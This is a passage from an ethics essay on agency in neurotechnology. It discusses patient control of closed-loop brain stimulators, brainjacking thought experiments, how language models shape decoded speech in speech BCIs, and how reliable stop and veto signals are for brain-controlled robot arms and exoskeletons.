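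*Modulating Agency* (Brown, 2019) develops the idea from the experience of people who live with stimulators. Some people with implants for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder could not tell whether an action was theirs or a side effect. Brown thinks users form a working partnership with the device, and that it is unhelpful to describe it as an outside force that takes agency away or gives it back. Some users learn skills for managing the partnership, such as trading one symptom against another.

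A threshold on a brain rhythm can't explain its settings, listen to an objection or change its mind as a friend can, so the relationship that supports the patient is mostly with the people who choose the threshold. That makes the proposal more practical, since clinicians can regularly ask her whether the stimulation is helping her live as she wants to. Relatives can also make things worse. One participant in a focus group Klein ran said that whenever they felt unwell, their family told them to flip a switch or get their settings adjusted.

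Schönau and colleagues try to organize these concerns in what they call an Agency Map. It has four dimensions, each of which they link to something a person must be able to do:

| Dimension | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Control her actions intentionally |
| Privacy | Negotiate who has access to her body, her data and her decisions |
| Authenticity | Connect her past, present and future selves |
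| Trust | Rely on her own senses and judgement |

They illustrate the map with Cora, an imaginary 28-year-old whose depression has taken away her friendships and her love of dancing. She hopes a closed-loop stimulator will make her more like her old self. It may do so by lifting her mood, but she may also start to doubt whether a good evening came from her or the stimulator, and others might want to see the device's record of her moods. The map is useful because it shows how a treatment can solve a problem in one dimension and cause one in another. It doesn't show how to weigh these effects, such as how much loss of privacy regaining a love of dancing would justify. It also describes agency as the user experiences it, so it may miss changes the user cannot feel.

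### What patients say

The best evidence on how much control patients want comes from Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*. They interviewed 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery for constant stimulation and again three and six months after it. Participants rated how much control they had over their lives and how much they wanted over the stimulator's settings. The researchers expected both ratings to rise.

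Ratings of control over life did rise, but the wish to control the stimulator fell. People whose sense of control over life grew more also tended to lose more of their wish to control the device, although the link was modest (r = −0.31). The interviews show the same shift among the 39 people who completed all three. Each person could voice more than one view, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

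| What people said they wanted | Before surgery | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control over the settings | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Control shared with the clinical team | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| No control beyond switching on and off | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

Many patients said they trusted the team, were happy with how the device was working, or were afraid of harming themselves. They seem to have cared about controlling their lives, and about the settings only as a means to that. This is strong evidence that someone can hand over control of a device and gain control overall. It does not show that they would hand control to an algorithm, because they gave it to clinicians they knew and could telephone.

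Psychiatric patients were more divided when Klein and colleagues asked about closed-loop devices directly. They spoke to 15 people who had constant stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, eight in focus groups and seven in interviews. Most did not want sole or main control of the stimulation and preferred to leave the settings to the clinical team. According to *Using brain-computer interfaces*, some expected a closed-loop device to help them express themselves, while others feared it would distort their sense of self. Some worried that other people would credit the device with whatever they said or did. None had used a closed-loop device, so these were predictions.

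In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the adaptive stimulation researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One researcher thought that patients would see a tremor as a malfunction but their mood as part of who they are.

Reports of estrangement come mostly from people with constant stimulators. In a study by Michael Schüpbach and colleagues, about two thirds of 29 people with Parkinson's disease said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 patients, and eight described changes in how they saw themselves. One of the 17 had felt unlike themselves but knew that the stimulation had gone up that day and that someone could fix it. The patient said that with drugs, such changes happen gradually and go unnoticed. Automatic adjustment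 could hide the cause from patients, because the settings would change without an appointment.

Other patients say that stimulation made them feel like themselves again. Fleeting and colleagues cite a study in which people with Parkinson's disease said stimulation had restored the personal qualities they valued most, which standard movement scales do not measure. In Merner and colleagues' interviews, the share of people who said symptoms reduced their control over life fell from 53.8% before surgery to 23.1% six months later. Before treatment, the disease already determined when these people could walk, speak or hold a cup. The fair comparison is with life under the illness, and by that standard many of them gained agency.

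The same person can both gain agency and feel estranged. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a woman whose implant lets her move better, but who never feels that it belongs to her and feels less like the one acting.

An implant can have these effects without stimulating anything. Merner and colleagues summarize interviews by Gilbert's group with six people whose implants warned them of likely seizures. The patients then decided whether to take medication, sit down or stay at home. Some felt more in control and others less. Since the device only gave information, direct changes to brain activity can't explain the loss of control. Living with constant predictions about one's own brain may be enough to cause it. Six people are too few to show how common either reaction is.

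### Letting the patient steer

A warning leaves the decision with the patient, and engineers could also let the patient control stimulation. In *Personal Responsibility in the Age of User-Controlled Neuroprosthetics*, Brown, Moore and colleagues (2016) discuss a stimulator with a built-in BCI that the patient could use to raise or lower the stimulation by thinking a command.

In one thought experiment, Janet is a 64-year-old financial adviser with advanced Parkinson's disease. Brain stimulation stops her tremor but makes her speech unclear. If her tremor started halfway through a presentation, an automatic device would detect it and stimulate her brain, and her audience would stop understanding her. Janet would rather shake and be understood. With a device she controls, she could turn the stimulation down until she had finished talking. In the best version, the device would run automatically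 until she gave a command.

The automatic controller in this example detects the tremor correctly and treats it effectively. But whether tremor is worse than slurred speech depends on what Janet is doing and what she cares about, which can't be read from any brain rhythm. This is the strongest reason to let patients control the device, and it holds however good the recordings become.

Giving Janet control over the stimulation has drawbacks. She has to learn to produce the command reliably, and the decoder will sometimes misread her signals. She also has to monitor her symptoms, which a good automatic device would let her forget. Brown and colleagues add that she might use her control badly and harm somebody, for instance by leaving the stimulation off when she needs steady hands. They still think giving patients this control is permissible and may be better for them than full automation.

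The argument is weaker for psychiatric stimulation, because there the device can alter the judgement that steers it. Janet's view of slurred speech probably stays the same whether the stimulator is on or off. Someone whose stimulation makes her euphoric may see no reason to turn it down, and someone with severe depression may see no point in turning it up. Her choices could then follow the current setting more than her settled wishes. A clinician could limit the range within which she steers, or she could agree in advance on when others may step in. Both solutions return some of the control to other people, as the relational view would expect. (How far a patient can stop a device at all is a separate matter.)

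### When someone else takes control

In the hardest cases, someone the patient never authorized changes the settings. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, call this brainjacking. They knew of no such attack on a brain stimulator, but attackers had shown they could interfere with insulin pumps and pacemakers. An intruder could switch off the treatment, cause pain or, with knowledge of the patient, try to change her moods and impulses.

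Pugh and colleagues distinguish two parts of autonomy, deciding for oneself and being able to act on the decision. In their first case, a hacker takes control of the stimulator that treats Alex's Parkinson's disease. If the hacker turns it off, Alex still knows what he wants to do but can't get his body to do it. The attack damages his ability to act but not his decisions, much as stealing someone's wheelchair would.

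In another of their cases, stimulation makes Carl hypersexual, so he uses it only at home. A hacker switches it on while he is out shopping, and he harasses someone. Here the attack alters the desire itself. Even if Carl endorsed the desire then, an externalist can say it was not his, because a stranger caused it. An internalist must find another explanation, perhaps that Carl had already rejected the desire when he decided to keep the stimulation at home. Afterwards Carl does not feel very different, and he begins to doubt whether any of his actions are his own. The hacker has also damaged his trust in himself, one of the four dimensions on the Agency Map.

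The most difficult case is Betty, who has severe anorexia and agreed to brain stimulation that helped her eat. She then decides that anorexia is part of who she is and wants to stop the stimulation. Her frightened parents consider taking control of the device. If the illness is distorting her decision, secret stimulation might restore her capacity to make a better one, and Pugh and colleagues accept that unauthorized control could sometimes increase some aspects of a person's autonomy. But her parents would have to assume that her refusal comes from the illness, which is the point in dispute. Acting in secret would also deny her the chance to argue with them. Even if stimulation improved her ability to decide, that alone would not make it right to override the decision she has made.

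A closed-loop device could cause a similar problem without a hacker. Tesink and colleagues imagine a patient who agrees to stimulation to steady her mood. After some months, the device's self-learning algorithm begins to stimulate her brain's reward system, which prevents a depressive episode but makes her euphoric and impulsive. They compare the device to a surgeon who has permission to remove a cyst and performs a second operation while the patient is unconscious. Agreeing to adaptive treatment does not mean agreeing to every change the algorithm might make.

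Devices now on sale follow a rhythm and stay within limits that clinicians have set, so a patient can try both ends of the range before agreeing to it. The problem will become real if manufacturers let algorithms choose new targets or patterns of stimulation. Requiring fresh consent before a device leaves the agreed range would solve much of it, though Tesink and colleagues point out that waiting for approval could be dangerous when a device must act within seconds.

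They also ask whether the device and the patient are two agents, one agent, or a hybrid. The answer matters because people usually hold rights against others, not themselves. If the device is a separate agent of a minimal kind, which many philosophers dispute, it can violate her right not to have others interfere with her mind. If it has become part of her, the euphoria violates her rights no more than an unwanted memory would.

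The one-agent view has the awkward consequence that the more deeply a device is involved in a patient's thoughts and choices, the less protection she has from what it does to her. This is a good reason not to infer her consent from how closely she and the device work together. The view also would not excuse a hacker, who is a separate person whatever the device is. If Carl's stimulator had become part of Carl, then the stranger who switched it on took control of part of him.

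## Whose words are they when a language model completes decoded speech?

A speech BCI records the brain activity of someone who is trying to talk and turns it into text or a synthetic voice. It combines a noisy signal with an estimate of what the user probably wants, as does the software that infers which cup a robot arm should reach for. But people rarely care which path the arm takes to the cup, while they often care a great deal about their wording, so a sentence can get the right message across and still not be what the speaker was trying to say.

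### From brain signals to a sentence

In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at the University of California, Davis. While the user tries to talk, electrodes record activity in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates the probability that he is attempting each of 39 English speech sounds. A language model, which holds statistics on how often words follow one another, then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for likely sequences. When he stops, a large language model rescores the best candidates. Software can read the highest-scoring sentence aloud in a synthetic voice that resembles the one he had before he fell ill.

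The principle is Bayes' rule again:

P(sentence | brain signals) ∝ P(brain signals | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor on the right depends on the user's brain activity. The second comes mostly from text that other people wrote.

Suppose the woman with the robot arm also loses her speech and gets a speech implant. Her sister has just eaten the last of her chocolates, and the woman tries to say "You've been a good fiend", an old joke between them. Her brain signals fit "fiend" 25 times better than "friend", but the language model gives "friend" a probability 400 times higher at the end of that sentence. Combined, the odds favor "friend" by 400 to 25, or 16 to 1, so the synthetic voice says "You've been a good friend" instead.

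Designers can give the language model less weight. If they replaced its odds of 400 with their square root, 20, "fiend" would win by 25 to 20. But the software would also print "fiend" more often when she meant "friend" and the signal was noisy. If the numbers are accurate, 16 out of 17 people whose signals looked like this meant "friend", so when the language model has its full weight, the errors fall on the person who says something unusual.

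Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, accept that a language model may bend a message towards common phrasing. They compare its present role to autocorrect and argue that it still brings the output closer to what users mean, because decoding without it is so inaccurate. Restricting the model would therefore not necessarily give users more control. This argument is convincing for sentences on average, but less so for jokes, nicknames and insults, where users often intend the improbable word. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, also warn that language statistics can dominate the neural evidence when a decoder targets high-level content such as meaning.

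### Two years of use at home

The user in the Davis study is Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerves that control movement. Surgeons implanted four arrays with 256 electrodes in 2023, when he was 45. At first a researcher had to be present whenever he used the system. About nine months after the operation, his carers began connecting the equipment themselves, and he could then use it whenever he liked.

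By the end of the study he had used it for 3,801 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, averaging 56 words a minute. Before the implant he had managed six or seven words a minute, either through someone practised at understanding him or with a mouse he moved with his head. He also kept a full-time job.

The system got 99.2% of words right when Harrell copied sentences from a screen. In his own conversations nobody else knew what he was trying to say, so he rated the results himself. He counted "cat" for "cats" as an error. By his ratings, 53.3% of sentences were right the first time and he corrected another 12.9%. He rated 26.1% as mostly correct, meaning at least about two thirds of the words were right, and 7.7% as incorrect.

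Much of the gap between 99% and 53% comes from counting sentences instead of words. Harrell came to prefer mouthing words silently, which tired him less than trying to voice them. The decoder was less accurate when he did this, getting 96.5% of words right in one set of copying tests. At that rate, a ten-word sentence has about a 30% chance of containing an error, if errors are independent. He also ran sentences together, once producing 215 words in one go, and the decoder was less accurate when he was tired.

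Words appear on the screen while he is trying to speak. After he stops, the software takes a second or two to produce a final version, and longer for long sentences. He can then correct it by looking at buttons or moving a cursor, rate it, and choose whether to have it read aloud or typed into his computer. In the sentences he corrected, he changed about one word in eight. He corrected only a little more than a quarter of the sentences that came out wrong, though some of the others date from before the correction tool existed. The figures do not show how many of the uncorrected sentences he used.

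Because the language model favours plausible sentences, its mistakes tend to be plausible too, and can be hard for anyone but the speaker to spot. Harrell marked the sentence "thank you and i will have this later" as having one wrong word. It makes sense, and only he could say which word was wrong.

UC Davis Health (2026) quotes Nicholas Card saying that Harrell can use the system to communicate "his own thoughts". According to the ratings, about two thirds of his sentences were his word for word. In most of the others, the thought was probably still his, but the software supplied some of the wording.

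### Correcting a sentence and composing a reply

Harrell's software guesses which words he is trying to say. Brad Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, uses AI to suggest what he might say. He also has ALS and cannot speak, and he uses his implant to move a cursor, type and click. According to Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*, he also has a chat app that listens to the conversation around him and offers possible replies written by the chatbot Grok. The app includes a clone of his old voice. "It is not perfect, but it keeps me in the conversation", Smith said.

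When a friend of Smith's wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, the app suggested a bouquet of carrots. Smith's brain activity had nothing to do with carrots until he saw the suggestion. If the app offers four replies and he picks one, his choice carries as much information as two yes-or-no answers, however long the reply is. Harrell's brain signals, by contrast, influence every word of his sentence, even where the language model has more influence.

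Smith doesn't seem to mistake the app's ideas for his own, since he said that "it comes up with some great ideas". But Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reports that he also uses Grok to draft posts on the social network X, and cites MIT Technology Review's concern that this blurs the line between what he intends to say and what the chatbot suggests. A reader who sees a post under his name, or a friend who hears his cloned voice, can't tell which phrases he typed and which he picked from suggestions. Khajehnejad and colleagues consider an AI a co-author when it paraphrases a user or predicts what she will say next, and they want interfaces to mark what the model inferred.

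The case for drafted replies is speed. Typing with a cursor is slow enough that the conversation may move on before the user finishes, and a reply in someone else's words may be better than silence. Sankaran and colleagues, who call this use autocomplete, think that users should decide how much control to give up for speed, and be able to decide differently in court than at dinner. Smith appears to have made that choice knowingly. The trade-off would be worse for someone whose app offered only its own suggestions, because she could not reject them all and type something else.

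### Can approving a sentence make it one's own?

The philosophers Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, argue that intentions are often less clear in speech than in movement. Someone reaching for a cup knows what would count as success. People often start a sentence with only what Maslen and Rainey call a hazy intention, such as to agree or to object, and find the words as they go. There may then be no finished sentence in the speaker's mind to check the output against.

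They conclude that speech BCIs should give users more control over the process than a robot arm needs to. A wheelchair user may be happy to let software choose the route, but much of what a speaker cares about is how something is said. Users also need control over whether anything is said. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't put words in my mouth* that hearing speech can falsely activate a BCI even when the user isn't trying to speak.

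Maslen and Rainey thought that predictive text on a phone leaves its user more control than a speech BCI would, because she sees a draft and has to press "send". They had in mind a device that speaks continuously. Harrell has a draft and something like a send button, which removes much of the difference. But *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, notes that a confirmation step takes time and can interrupt a conversation. Systems that produce sound while the user is still attempting the words leave no time for confirmation, so she can only correct herself afterwards, as other speakers do.

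Since users will never control every step, Maslen and Rainey base ownership on the speaker's relation to the result. On their account, a user owns a piece of synthetic speech if she would endorse it on critical reflection, knowing that the device had shaped it. She doesn't need to have felt that she was speaking. She might endorse the speech because it fits her values, desires and beliefs, or because she could give some other reason for standing by it.

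An exact match between intention and output is neither necessary nor sufficient for ownership in this sense. A device might accurately voice a passing thought that the user rejects, and people sometimes adopt words they did not produce, as when they tell a friend "you took the words out of my mouth". Maslen and Rainey add that if a device has learned someone's habits of speech, a phrase it predicts could be hers just because she has said and endorsed similar things before. On this view, the words about carrots can be Smith's if he would stand by the joke.

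Suppose it is now late in the evening, and the woman with the implant has been talking through it for ten hours. The screen shows "You've been a good friend". She notices the mistake but lets the sentence through, because fixing it would take several more selections with her eyes. She was teasing her sister, and what came out was a thank-you. Yet she does think her sister is a good friend and would endorse the sentence on reflection, so by Maslen and Rainey's test it is hers. The test shows that the sentence suits her, but not that she said it. A model with enough information about her could produce hundreds of sentences that she would endorse but had never thought of saying.

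She approved the sentence because she was tired, which is not a reason to call someone a friend. Rainey (2023), in *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, argues that the reasons for using a device in a particular way can differ from a speaker's reasons for saying something. A practised user might similarly stop trying to say "fiend" because the decoder never gets it right. Her words would then match her attempts, but the device would still have influenced what she said.

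A more serious mistake would be one that she misses. Her daughter asks about the weekend, she tries to say "I can't have visitors", and the screen shows "I can have visitors". She is too tired to notice and approves it. On Maslen and Rainey's account, the sentence isn't hers even though she approved it, because she would reject it on reflection. This seems right, but her daughter can see only that she approved it. For important decisions, Maslen and Rainey recommend caution and possibly a stricter standard than their own definition.

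Sankaran and colleagues suggest that a user could approve high-stakes messages with a signal that the decoder rarely confuses with speech, such as an attempted hand movement. That would show that she meant to approve something, but not that she had read the message carefully. Asking her the question again in different words, after she has rested, would be a better check, because the same error is unlikely to occur twice.

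A user's approval is better evidence of what she meant if she would have rejected a wrong sentence. Harrell withheld the top rating from nearly half of his initial decoded sentences, so his rating a sentence as correct is good evidence that it said what he meant. If an exhausted user would have approved "friend", "fiend" or "fund", her listener learns very little when she approves one of them. Fluent output can also make approval weaker evidence. Maslen and Rainey point out that people partly learn what they think by hearing themselves say it, so a user with a hazy intention may read a well-formed sentence and conclude that it was what she had in mind. Her approval would then be sincere, but the device would have helped to produce it.

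Approval is something like a signature. Someone who signs a letter her secretary drafted stands behind what it claims, though nobody assumes she chose every phrase. That is enough authorship for a request like "Can you turn on the air conditioning?" But choosing the words is a large part of making a joke, writing a love letter or apologizing, and approving them afterwards can't replace that choice. Harrell's ratings allow partial approval, since he can mark a sentence as mostly correct without adopting every word, but listeners don't hear that reservation when a synthetic voice reads the sentence aloud.

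Approving a sentence also affects how later ones are decoded. Card and colleagues keep training the decoder on the sentences that Harrell confirms as correct. If the woman's system did the same and she approved "friend" when she had attempted "fiend", the software would store that brain activity under the wrong word. If she did this on enough tired evenings, the joke would become harder to decode, even on a day when she had the energy to insist on it.

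## Can the user override the machine, and does that make the action the user's?

The meaning of a user's failure to object depends on whether she could have objected. Harrell can read a decoded sentence and reject it before anyone hears it. Someone whose robot arm is already moving has less time to object, and someone whose stimulator adjusts itself every few minutes may not know there is anything to reject.

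### Five kinds of override

A user can confirm a movement before it starts. Zhang and colleagues' headset came close to this by displaying the chosen command for five seconds, but looking away changed the command instead of cancelling it. *NeuroCommitSSM* (2026) treats committing to a movement as a separate decision. Its software uses brain, muscle and eye signals to estimate whether the user is ready to commit, and separately checks whether the robot can carry out the movement. The researchers tested it by replaying recordings from 32 people through the full robot system, so nobody was depending on the arm.

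Some systems let the user stop the machine while it is moving. The robotic arm that Collier and colleagues built stops when the user lets go of the joystick. Crea, Nann and colleagues (2018) describe a motorized exoskeleton that moves the wearer's own arm to pick up a cup and drink. Software plans the path, and the wearer can send the system back to its starting state at any time by looking sharply to the left.

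Users can also correct the path without stopping. A cursor user can pull against a drift, and someone using a robot arm with hindsight optimization can push towards the other cup, though the arm may not respond at once. Users could not correct Li and colleagues' simulated arm, because its goal stayed fixed for the whole grasp.

Systems that let users lower the assistance level are rarer. Collier and colleagues believed theirs was the first working system in which users could do this at any moment, with a dial.

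The last option, and the main one for people with brain stimulators, is switching the device off. A closed-loop stimulator acts too often for a patient to confirm each adjustment, so she can only approve a range in advance. Some implants give patients even less control. Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, point to implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart when they detect a dangerous rhythm. In observational studies, up to 13% of patients received unnecessary shocks, which they could not refuse, because the algorithm misclassified their heartbeat.

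### When the stop command uses the same channel as the error

Letting go of a joystick works as an override because the hand is more reliable than the software. Someone who controls a robot through a brain implant lacks that advantage. If the decoder misreads their attempt to reach for a cup, it may also misread their attempt to stop, and the two failures will often occur together because fatigue or a bad electrode affects both.

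Seven healthy men used the exoskeleton that Crea and colleagues built. They imagined hand movements to make it grasp and release the cup, and looked to the right to start the other steps. The software detected the imagined movements 64.7% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 17.0% that varied widely between the men. At that detection rate, a stop command sent by imagining a movement would fail more than one time in three. Crea and colleagues conclude that every brain-controlled device needs a veto, since no existing decoder is reliable enough to rule out false alarms.

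A device designed to move only while the user wants it to can still move when the user doesn't. Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)*, tested 12 healthy people with a motorized glove that closed their hand for as long as an EEG decoder detected an imagined grasp. A green square told them to close the hand and a red one told them to keep it still. Resting should have stopped the glove, like letting go of a joystick. But in 45.9% of the red trials, the decoder falsely detected imagined grasps and the hand closed by more than a quarter of its range, the researchers' safety limit.

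When the same people could also cancel the movement with a sideways look, they broke the limit in 10.1% of red trials. The glove still closed almost as far when it was supposed to (61% of its range, compared with 64% before). They used the override in about 61% of trials, so it had become an ordinary part of controlling the hand.

An unreliable signal is less of a problem when it is used to confirm movements than when it is used to stop them. If the software misses a confirmation, the arm stays still and the user tries again, but if it misses a stop command, the arm keeps moving. A designer with only one unreliable signal should therefore use it to permit movements in short steps rather than rely on it to stop them.

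### How much time there is to stop

At its top speed of 0.1 metres per second, the arm in the study by Collier and colleagues takes 2 seconds to reach an object 20 cm away. Suppose it is heading for the wrong cup. The woman might need half a second to notice and another 0.4 seconds to react. If her decoder averages brain activity over the past second, its output takes a full second to reflect only her attempt to stop, so the arm stops after 1.9 seconds, 1 cm from the cup. If the software reacts once half of that second reflects her attempt, the arm stops after 1.4 seconds, 6 cm from the cup. Averaging over a shorter time would stop the arm sooner, but the signal would be noisier and the arm would stop more often for no reason.

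Measured delays suggest that this example assumes too short a delay for EEG. In the exoskeleton experiment, users took 2.75 seconds on average to start a step by imagining a movement. In that time, the arm in the example would travel 27.5 cm and pass the cup. Using their eyes, they took 1.49 seconds, or about 15 cm of travel. They were also waiting to give those commands, whereas a wrong movement would take them by surprise. Implants are faster. The decoder in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026) smooths its input with a 440-millisecond filter.

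A simple remedy is to move more slowly. At 5 cm per second the same reach takes 4 seconds, and the stop that arrived with 1 cm to spare now arrives with more than 10 cm. Every reach then takes longer, including those where nothing goes wrong.

### Stopping by another route

Most researchers look for a stop signal that doesn't depend on the movement decoder. Many people with paralysis can still move their eyes, and electrodes beside the eyes pick up a full sideways look as a large, clear voltage. *The Berlin Bimanual Test for Tetraplegia (BeBiTT)* describes a hand exoskeleton for people with tetraplegia that closes when the decoder detects an attempt to grasp. A sideways look opens the hand or stops an unintended closing. Blinking works too. *A Comprehensive Framework for Eye Tracking*, a review, reports a blink-operated wheelchair switch with 99.5% accuracy.

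| Signal | Detected | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined hand movement, EEG (Crea and colleagues) | 64.7% | 17.0% | 2.75 s to start a step |
| Sideways look (Crea and colleagues) | 94.3% | 5.7% | 1.49 s to start a step |
| Blink switch (*A Comprehensive Framework for Eye Tracking*) | 99.5% accuracy overall | Not given separately | 1.30 s to respond |

These figures come from people giving commands on cue. At home, people also look sideways at a visitor or blink at dust without meaning to give a command, and Crea and colleagues did not test how reliable the leftward look was as a veto. Stopping also returned both exoskeletons to their starting state. For the glove, that meant a fully open hand, which could drop a cup of hot coffee.

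Other movements can stop the robot if the user can make them. *Control Without Control* (2026), on robots that respond to people's unprompted behaviour, cites a wearable device from 2012 called the "wouse", which detects a wince and stops an assistive robot. A person in pain doesn't have to remember to wince. A carer can also hold a stop button, which doesn't rely on the brain signal. But the carer must be in the room, pay attention and guess whether the user dislikes what the arm is doing.

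### Detecting the user's reaction to an error

When people notice that something has gone wrong, their EEG shows a characteristic response, the error-related potential. Software that detects it could stop the arm without waiting for a command.

In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control of a robot* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019), 15 healthy people steered a robot arm towards a target by moving their right hand. In 30% of trials the robot suddenly stopped responding and rose by 5 cm. If the software detected an error response in the person's brain signals, the arm came down again and the person regained control. The software caught 70% of the errors and raised no false alarm in 86.8% of the trials without an error, which lasted about two seconds each. The researchers recorded the false alarms but did not let them affect the robot,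 so the participants never experienced them.

Even rare false alarms add up. Suppose a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any second. The chance that a one-minute task escapes interruption is 0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times, or 0.55, so the detector interrupts about 45% of such tasks. The rate in the experiment works out at nearly 7% per second, at which fewer than 2 in 100 one-minute tasks would finish undisturbed. To interrupt only one task in 20, a detector would have to average about 20 minutes between false alarms. (This assumes that false alarms are independent. If they came in clusters, they would spoil fewer tasks.)

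The signal is also weaker in some of the people who need it. The same group later tested eight people with spinal cord injuries and eight without. According to their review, *Feel Your Reach*, the injured participants' error responses were smaller on average and varied more in shape, though detection worked better than chance in everyone whose response was clear. The signal is late as well. In *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured*, the EEG used for detection began on average 0.45 seconds after the error and lasted 0.385 seconds, so an arm moving at 0.1 metres per second would have gone more than 8 cm by the end of it.

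Crea and colleagues argued that for this reason no BCI can provide the last-moment veto that people have over their own movements. Implants may partly avoid this limit. Gontier and colleagues studied four men with spinal cord injuries who controlled a cursor through electrodes in the motor cortex. They counted an error whenever the cursor was moving away from its target, and trained software to recognize the brain activity that accompanied these errors. That activity had already changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to move away.

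Three of the men then used the detector live. When it signalled an error, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30%. All three found the task easier. One man, who had hit only 37% of targets in earlier sessions, hit more with the detector, although his paths were no straighter. Another was already hitting nearly all of his targets and gained little. The same detector, trained only on the simple cursor task, also helped in a video game where the user had to hold a cup steady under an ice dispenser.

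Slowing down is a good response to an uncertain alarm because a false alarm then causes only a moment's delay. A false-alarm rate that would ruin a stop detector therefore matters much less. In an earlier study of two monkeys, *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups*, the software stopped the movement completely. According to Gontier and colleagues, only one of the animals became reliably better at stopping on the target.

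These results also complicate the worry about a shared channel, because the detector read the same electrodes as the decoder and still helped, most of all where control was poor. But it has to be recalibrated every day, and it detects a cursor going astray, not a change of mind. If the woman remembers halfway through the reach that her coffee has gone cold, the arm is still doing what she asked, so her brain may register no error. The slowing also happens without any decision on her part, so it makes the movement more accurate without giving her a power she can choose whether to use.

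### Does an unused power to stop make the action hers?

Suppose the woman has a working stop signal. The arm moves to the cup along a path the software chose, and she watches and does nothing.

Harry Frankfurt, whose thought experiment Roskies adapted, gave a reason to call this movement hers. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may be happy with its speed and direction and never touch the controls. On Frankfurt's view, the driver still guides the car because he is ready and able to intervene, so control doesn't require constant commands.

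Metzinger (2013), in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, proposes that a person who controls a device by imagining or intending movements is responsible for an action if she was able to suspend or terminate it when it happened. He calls this ability veto-autonomy. It is a kind of self-control, an action directed at another action. He thinks brain-controlled devices may weaken it because they blur the distinction between imagining a movement and making one.

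Metzinger illustrates this with a man in a brain scanner who is controlling a distant robot and seeing through its eyes. The man's ex-wife's new husband walks in. A violent fantasy flashes through the man's mind, and before he can suppress it, the robot kills the visitor. Metzinger would hold the man responsible only if he could have stopped the robot, either by a mental act or by hitting a STOP button beside his hand, and demonstrably had enough time to do so. He compares the case to anarchic hand syndrome, in which one of a patient's hands acts against her wishes and she may have to restrain it with the other.

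The principle is about responsibility and would need two changes to serve as an account of authorship. First, the power to stop an action can't be enough to make someone its author. Otherwise, every passenger within reach of a train's emergency brake would be driving the train, and a carer with a stop button would be reaching for the woman's cup. Metzinger avoids this by applying his principle only to someone whose own mental activity is driving the device, but then authorship depends largely on that activity. Second, the power to stop isn't always necessary. If the woman's stop signal had failed that morning without her knowing, and she reached for the cup because she wanted it, the reach would be just as much hers.

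The user's veto matters most for the parts of a movement she didn't intend, such as those that come from a passing fantasy, a decoder error or a software detour. The fact that she didn't stop them is the only thing that could connect her to them, and it counts as allowing them only under certain conditions.

Choosing not to override a movement can make it the user's action only if she noticed the movement. If she was talking to her daughter when the robot arm's elbow swung wide and broke a glass, she didn't decide to let it. Frankfurt's driver is watching the road, but good assistance encourages people to stop watching, and some users in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment followed the robot without realizing that they were no longer steering. People are sometimes to blame for not paying attention, so the user may be answerable for the broken glass, but that doesn't make the elbow's movement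 something she did.

She also needs time, which Metzinger builds into his principle. With 1 cm to spare, she has no time to use a stop command. Brown and colleagues give a related case in which Janet, the financial adviser who controls her own stimulator, is driving her grandchildren. The stimulation steadies her hands but slurs her speech, so she briefly turns it down to scold them. When she sees debris in the road, she wills the stimulation back up, but it takes several seconds to rise, and she hits the debris and another car. By then she could do nothing about the tremor. The earlier choice to turn the stimulation down was hers, made when she had all the time she needed.

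It is harder to ensure that the user understands what the machine is doing. The woman can see the elbow moving, but if she assumes that the software keeps it clear of the glass, she has no reason to stop it. She may not be able to see a stimulator's adjustments at all. Kellmeyer and colleagues compare two versions of a device for epilepsy. One detects a rising risk of seizures and acts without telling the patient. The other shows her the risk as a traffic light, so she can get off her bicycle when it turns yellow. They argue that the second device gives her more autonomy and also more responsibility, because she can only respond to a risk that she knows about. But the extra control is a burden. In interviews, how acceptable patients found such devices depended on whether the device disrupted their daily routine.

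Finally, the consequences of stopping may deter the user. If an exoskeleton's wearer cancels a movement because it is slightly off, he has to begin the sequence again, which takes several seconds per step. A patient who switches off her stimulator gets her tremor back. People put up with a great deal to avoid such consequences, so their not stopping the machine is weak evidence that they approve of what it does.

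An observer can estimate how likely a movement is to be right if the woman doesn't stop it. Suppose that one movement in five is wrong, and that she stops 90% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. Of every 100 movements, 76 right ones and 2 wrong ones continue, so a movement that she doesn't stop is right 97% of the time. If she is tired and stops only 20% of the wrong ones, 16 wrong movements continue along with the 76 right ones, and the figure falls to 83%, barely above the 80% that an observer would assume without watching her. A designer could measure how often she stops wrong movements by occasionally making a harmless one, with her agreement. None of the studies of stop signals described here did this in daily life.

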